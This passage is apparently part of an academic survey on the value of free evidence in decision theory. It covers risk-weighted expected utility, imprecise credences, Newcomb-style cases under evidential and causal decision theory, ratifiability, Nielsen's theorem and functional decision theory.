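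Buchak's answer defends the Allais preferences against the charge of irrationality, but Ahmed and Salow's counterexample still depends on sophisticated choice, as they acknowledge in a note. Ye makes the same point about the existing arguments for refusing evidence. A resolute agent with Allais preferences loses nothing by looking. But she must take a sure million after learning that h3 is false, even though she would by then much prefer the gamble, and critics think it irrational to act against one's present preferences in this way. So the case refutes Good's theorem only if the Allais preferences are rational and rational agents can't hold themselves to a plan that they no longer like.

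### Whether free evidence can support Independence

Ahmed and Salow decline to argue that rationality requires Independence on the grounds that a rational person would always accept free evidence and people who violate Independence sometimes wouldn't. They think the claim that a rational person would always accept free evidence is plausible only to someone who already accepts Independence.

They agree that learning helps with a bet that the evidence settles for certain, but evidence that leaves a bet unsettled can mislead. In the choice between a3 and a4, the news that h3 is false leaves open whether h1 or h2 holds. If h1 holds, she will switch to a3 because of true information and get nothing, when a4 would have paid her $1 million. The chance of this is only 0.01, and an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would accept it for the 0.10 chance of $5 million. People who reject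 Independence dispute that one must always accept such a trade.

Ahmed and Salow take no stand on whether Independence is compulsory, so they don't say that the Allais preferences are rational. They claim only that Independence isn't obviously compulsory in the way that the transitivity of preference has seemed to be. They also cite a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that makes expected utility theory look less natural than it first appears, because it shows that the theory can require someone who is merely cautious about small bets to be extremely cautious about large ones. Take someone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last, and who would always turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

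### Whether avoiding evidence is an epistemic fault

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that the gains from good evidence don't always offset the risk of misleading evidence, and that a person's epistemic and practical goals can therefore conflict. She suggests that this could explain why avoiding evidence seems odd, since doing so may be practically rational but epistemically wrong.

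Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails if Buchak's own account of risk is right. They assume that gathering evidence is epistemically rational when it promotes accuracy, which is how close one's credence is to 1 if a proposition is true and to 0 if it is false. On Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk concerns how she pursues her goals, whatever they are. So someone whose goal is accuracy should be as cautious in pursuing it as she is with money, and should maximise risk-weighted expected accuracy.

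It doesn't immediately follow that she will avoid evidence. Her credences already fix how accurate she can expect to be, so one can't simply relabel the prizes in the Allais gambles as amounts of accuracy. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore construct a new case. An agent with r(p) = p² has a credence of 0.65 in some proposition. An observation is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6, and has a 0.45 chance of moving it in the wrong direction. On one accuracy measure they propose for such an agent, where higher scores are better, not looking scores −0.455 and looking scores −0.470. They prove that not looking scores better here on every measure that meets their conditions, and that similar cases exist for any agent whose r(p) varies smoothly and is below p whenever p is between 0 and 1. By contrast, Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that relevant evidence always improves expected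 accuracy for a risk-neutral agent.

One of Campbell-Moore and Salow's conditions is that there be a measure of accuracy on which a rational agent rates her own credence above any other. No single measure does this for all attitudes to risk, so they have to let the right measure vary from person to person. Anyone who thinks that accuracy is the same thing for everyone will find this hard to accept, though they could take it as a reason to reject Buchak's theory instead. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave that possibility open, concluding only that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be epistemically commendable.

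### An application to privileged groups

Kinney and Bright, in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, use Buchak's theory to suggest why members of dominant groups often know little about their own advantages, even when the information is easy to find. In their main example, John, a white man about to take a train, can buy a ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass and risk a $250 fine if a conductor inspects it closely. John thinks there is a 0.2 chance that inspections favour white passengers. If they do, his chance of close inspection is 0.1; otherwise it is 0.5.

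Without further information, John buys a ticket. If he learned that inspections were biased in his favour, he would borrow the pass. An expected-utility maximiser in his position would pay up to $5 to find out. But if John weighs risk by r(p) = p², he would pay up to $6.30 not to find out. Learning about the bias would tempt him into a gamble that might end in a fine, so he now thinks it safer not to know. Kinney and Bright contrast him with Kelly, a person of colour who has no such reason to avoid the information, because her risk of inspection is high enough that she would buy a ticket whether or not the system was biased.

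The argument doesn't require John to be hostile to anyone, and he may even want to end racial inequality. Kinney and Bright think morality will usually require people to learn about their privileges, so they don't conclude that his ignorance is morally acceptable. They worry that campaigns to inform people may achieve little if the audience has a reason not to listen.

Ahmed and Salow present this as a way such ignorance could arise, and say that more evidence is needed to show that it does arise this way. Researchers would have to find out whether people turn down free information to avoid being drawn into riskier choices, and whether members of privileged groups overestimate their chances of being punished. The example also depends on sophisticated choice, because if John could resolve to buy a ticket whatever he learned, he would have no reason to avoid learning the facts about inspections.

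### Imprecise credences

An agent may also depart from expected utility theory because she has no exact credences. Ahmed and Salow regard the resulting failures of Good's theorem as closer to the Allais case than to the clock, since the evidence can be perfectly clear. In Pettigrew's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet whose chances they know. The structure matches Allais's, with yellow in place of h3, so in one of the two choices these people may pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

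Decision theorists often represent such a state of mind by a set of probability functions. Steele and Bradley (2016) argue in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that how bad the consequences are depends on the rule for choosing with such a set. Suppose that one urn contains only black balls and another only white ones, and you have no idea which is which. A fair coin decides which urn a ball will come from. You can take a bet that pays 3 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 1/2, so the bet's expected value is 1. But if you learn which urn the coin selected, your credence in black will range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value from −1 to 3. If you judge each option by its lowest expected value, you will then refuse the bet and get 0. Beforehand, you would therefore pay almost 1 not to learn which urn it was.

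Steele and Bradley prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better according to every probability function in the set. An agent who follows it may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to, because accepting the evidence is also always permissible. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) takes a different approach to preserving what is right in Good's result, and argues that rational agents with imprecise credences still defer to their better-informed selves.

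## Newcomb's problem: evidential and causal decision theorists who refuse to look

An agent who sees clearly, has exact credences and maximises expected utility may still refuse free evidence when her own acts are evidence about things she can't influence. Other authors found these cases, mostly while arguing about evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT). Ahmed has defended EDT at length elsewhere, which may be why people sometimes connect *Don't Look Now* with that dispute.

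### How the two theories weight the states

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

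Let k stand for a way things might be that your act can't influence (here, that the opaque box is full or that it is empty), and let a(k) be what act a pays if k is true. The two theories value the act as follows:

EDT: V(a) = Σₖ Cr(k | a) · a(k)

CDT: U(a) = Σₖ Cr(k) · a(k)

EDT weights each state by its probability given the act. Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. CDT weights each state by its unconditional probability. If you have credence x that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000x. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever x is, so CDT recommends taking both.

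Good's formula also gives each state the same weight for every act. This makes no difference when acts are not evidence about states, because the formulas for EDT and CDT then agree. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, points out that Savage's framework tacitly assumes this independence. Ahmed and Salow's definition of free evidence doesn't guarantee independence, because it excludes only observations that causally affect what the acts would achieve. Glancing into the opaque box doesn't move any money, so it is free by their definition, but an EDT agent can still regard her decision to glance as bad news.

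### Paying not to see the opaque box

Skyrms describes an experimenter who offers you a peek into the opaque box and warns you that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An EDT agent will decline. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) discusses a version called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will show you the box's contents unless you pay them $1. The predictor forecasts both whether you will pay and which boxes you will take.

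Suppose an EDT agent looks. If she sees the million, she will take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. If she sees an empty box, she will also take both, because $1,000 is more than nothing. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, she therefore faces this choice:

| First choice | What she then takes | Chance that the opaque box is full | Expected payoff |
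|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Pay $1 not to look | Opaque box only | 0.99 | $989,999 |

The EDT agent pays the dollar to avoid looking, and would pay almost $979,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she has no reason to pay. The EDT agent refuses to look even when the predictor isn't especially accurate. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells works through a version in which the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time. Taking one box straight away is then worth $600,000, and looking first is worth $401,000.

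Looking would tell the agent whether the box is full, so Questions holds. Ahmed and Salow don't discuss the case, but it follows from their definitions that Equivalence fails for her. Suppose a clerk will see the contents and carry out her instructions, which the predictor forecasts as reliably as everything else. The instruction "take the opaque box only, whatever you see" is worth $990,000, and "take both, whatever you see" is worth $11,000. She would never give the clerk the second instruction, but if she looks for herself, she will take both boxes whatever she sees.

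In the Red Rum bet, you could find the best plan by finding the best act for each answer separately. An EDT agent can't do that in Newcomb's problem, because her plan is evidence about which answer is true. Changing her instruction from one box to both adds $1,000 to the payoff whatever the opaque box holds, but greatly lowers her probability that the box holds $1 million. Once she has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so only the extra $1,000 matters.

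At the outset, as Isaacs and Levinstein note, she would rather commit to taking one box and keep her dollar, but she can't. She is like the agent with Allais preferences, who also pays to keep her later self from making a choice she now disapproves of. A resolute EDT agent would look for free and still take only the opaque box. About one time in a hundred, she would see that the box was empty and take it anyway, leaving $1,000 behind.

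### When the act of looking is itself evidence

Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for CDT in its general form, as long as the information is free and affects only the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, found an exception. A symptomatic act is evidence for a state of the world that it does nothing to bring about. If observing is a symptomatic act, and the agent knows that she will follow CDT afterwards, observing can be irrational under CDT.

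Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives a simplified version of Maher's example. A black box and a white box each contain a quarter. You can bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. You get both quarters if you are right and pay $1 if you are wrong. Before deciding whether to bet, you may look in the white box for free. Professor Finkelstein, who runs the experiment, has already predicted whether you would look. He put the quarter in the black box heads up if he expected you to look, and tails up if he didn't.

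Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's figures for a very reliable Finkelstein are inconsistent, but the example is easy to repair. Suppose you think you are equally likely to look or not, and Finkelstein's prediction is right nine times in ten either way. Suppose also that the quarter in the white box is no evidence about the one in the black box. Your credence in heads is now 0.5. It will rise to 0.9 if you look and fall to 0.1 if you don't.

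You will take the bet if you look, because it will then seem to be worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100, or 35 cents, and you will decline it if you don't. Under CDT, you value both options using your present credence of 0.5, because looking in one box can't turn over the coin in the other. By that credence, looking leads to a bet worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100, or −25 cents, while not looking leads to no bet, so you should not look. But an EDT agent would expect to gain 35 cents by looking.

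Equivalence fails here too, because the best plan under CDT, as evaluated now, is to decline the bet whatever you see, and you won't stick to that plan if you look. Maher shows that, under CDT, refusing a free observation is never better than making it if you can control your later choices. With that control, you could look in this example, decline the bet and lose nothing. Maher also shows that CDT can favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the agent's later choices may depend on what she learns from that act.

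Nothing you could see in the white box does any harm, and you would have the same reason not to sneeze if Finkelstein had predicted that instead. The example is therefore rather different from refusing to learn what is in a box, but the observation is still free and CDT advises against it.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to avoid this result by requiring acts to be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if, supposing you have chosen it, no alternative has a higher causal expected value. Supposing you look, your credence in heads is 0.9, so looking is worth 35 cents and not looking is worth nothing. Looking is therefore ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that this holds for symptomatic observations in general, provided that the agent trusts her later credences and that her later choices aren't evidence about the states. The proof is essentially Good's, with every credence taken on the supposition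 that the agent looks. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also assumes that looking is evidence about the states but not looking isn't. This can't be true if you give some credence to both looking and not looking and have no third option, but the result doesn't depend on it.

CDT with this requirement never forbids free observation, but it doesn't always require it. In the repaired example, not looking is also ratifiable. The requirement also creates a problem, which Andy Egan's psychopath button illustrates. Pressing the button kills every psychopath. You would like that, and you are confident that you aren't one, but you think that only a psychopath would press it. Whichever act you suppose you will choose, the other looks better. Neither act is therefore ratifiable, and a theory that forbids unratifiable acts forbids both.

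### Nielsen's theorem

EDT and CDT are both what *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls suppositional theories, which value an act by what the agent should expect on the supposition that she does it. EDT uses conditionalization for this supposition, while causal decision theories use imaging. Nielsen proves in *Only CDT Values Knowledge* (2024) that a suppositional theory always values free partitional evidence if and only if it is built on imaging.

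Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever you choose. You then have a credence of 0.495 in each of the two cases where she is right and 0.005 in each of the two where she is wrong. To conditionalize on taking one box, you eliminate the cases in which you take both and scale up the rest. Your credence that the opaque box is full rises from 0.5 to 0.99. To image on taking one box, you move your credence in each case to the case that would have held if you had taken one box. For example, you move your credence that you take both boxes and the opaque one is full to the case in which you take one box and it is full. Your credence that the opaque box is full stays at 0.5.

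Good's proof requires the present value of any act to equal the average of its values after each possible answer. Imaging preserves that equality. For a CDT agent with these credences, taking one box is worth $500,000 now. After she looks, it will be worth $1 million if she sees that the box is full and nothing if she sees that it is empty, an average of $500,000. For an EDT agent, taking one box has the same two values after looking but is worth $990,000 now.

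Maher's result doesn't contradict the theorem. An agent who gets purely partitional evidence updates only on the answer to a question, but someone who looks in Finkelstein's white box also updates on the fact that she looked. Her credence in heads will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 whatever she sees, so her possible later credences don't average out to her present one. If looking weren't evidence about the coin in the black box, looking would never be irrational according to CDT.

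Wells infers from Maher's result that violations of Good's theorem can't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, since both theories sometimes violate it. Wells instead objects that EDT sometimes permits evidence-gathering that it shouldn't. In one example, Sue can take box A or box B, one of which contains $100. A fair coin decided which, and a predictor set a red switch and a green switch based on the coin and on which box she expected Sue to take. If Sue sees that the red switch is on, EDT values A at $100 and B at about $67. If she sees that it is off, the values are about $33 and nothing. So she is certain to take A if she looks at the red switch and, by symmetry, B if she looks at the green one.

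Before Sue looks, each of her four options, taking either box or looking at either switch, is worth $50, so EDT permits them all. She can therefore choose which box EDT will later require her to take. Wells argues that rational requirements shouldn't be open to such manipulation. This objection doesn't depend on whether it is rational to refuse free evidence.

### Paying to spoil a signal

In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that it tells people to manage the news instead of improving their situation. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish it, partly because other theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to managing the news. They also regard Optional Newcomb as only mildly embarrassing for EDT, since the agent pays to prevent a later choice that she expects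 to be bad. They offer a case called Torture in which no later choice depends on the information.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads; otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

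If John doesn't pay, his credence that they will torture him is 0.9. If he pays, the two lights must be either red then red, or green then red. In the first case, the second light adds no information, so the probability of torture is 0.9. In the second, the two lights cancel out and the probability is 0.5. Since he doesn't know which case he is in, his credence is between 0.5 and 0.9, and EDT recommends paying. But paying can't change how the coin landed. People who pay see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture, but they are tortured just as often as people who don't pay.

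Isaacs and Levinstein compare this with a company that warns you the day before you get a migraine. For a fee, it will also send false alarms, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT doesn't recommend buying false alarms for the future, because they don't change your overall risk of a migraine. But if you receive a warning, learning that you had bought them in the past would be good news. John pays now because doing so is evidence that he may have paid before.

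The calculation depends on a disputed question about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about where or when one is. Some philosophers think such evidence should not affect credences about what the world is like. On that view, when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject this view, and they offer a variant that avoids the dispute. A second coin determines which of the two lights is bright and which is dim, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, his credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does, a small difference but easily worth a dollar to someone facing torture.

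Evidential decision theorists could also adopt a ratifiability requirement. Supposing John has decided to pay, his credence in torture is already lower, and he would do better to keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would probably change EDT's verdict, but they reject it because sometimes no act satisfies it. Skyrms objects that an agent testing a decision for ratifiability must take account of the fact that she is about to make it, which is itself free information. An EDT agent may have reason to refuse that information too, so a requirement meant to rescue EDT can conflict with it.

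According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed answers the ostrich charge by saying that "ostrich-like" has several meanings, some of which apply to every standard decision theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. He prefers to reserve the term for theories that recommend directly manipulating one's beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it isn't evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't insist on the word. They object that John pays for news that does him no good, and a narrower definition of "ostrich-like" doesn't answer that objection.

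### A theory meant to avoid both failures

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the value of information to argue for a rival to both evidential and causal decision theory. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If a predictor has modelled that function, those results include what the predictor does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow this theory never assign negative value to information and don't need ratifiability tests or binding commitments.

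In Optional Newcomb, such an agent would presumably take only the opaque box even after looking inside, since an accurate predictor would have foreseen that choice too. She could then look inside at no cost and still expect about $990,000. But like the resolute EDT agent, she would occasionally have to leave $1,000 behind and take a box she could see was empty. Anyone who finds that irrational is unlikely to be persuaded by the theory's treatment of free evidence.
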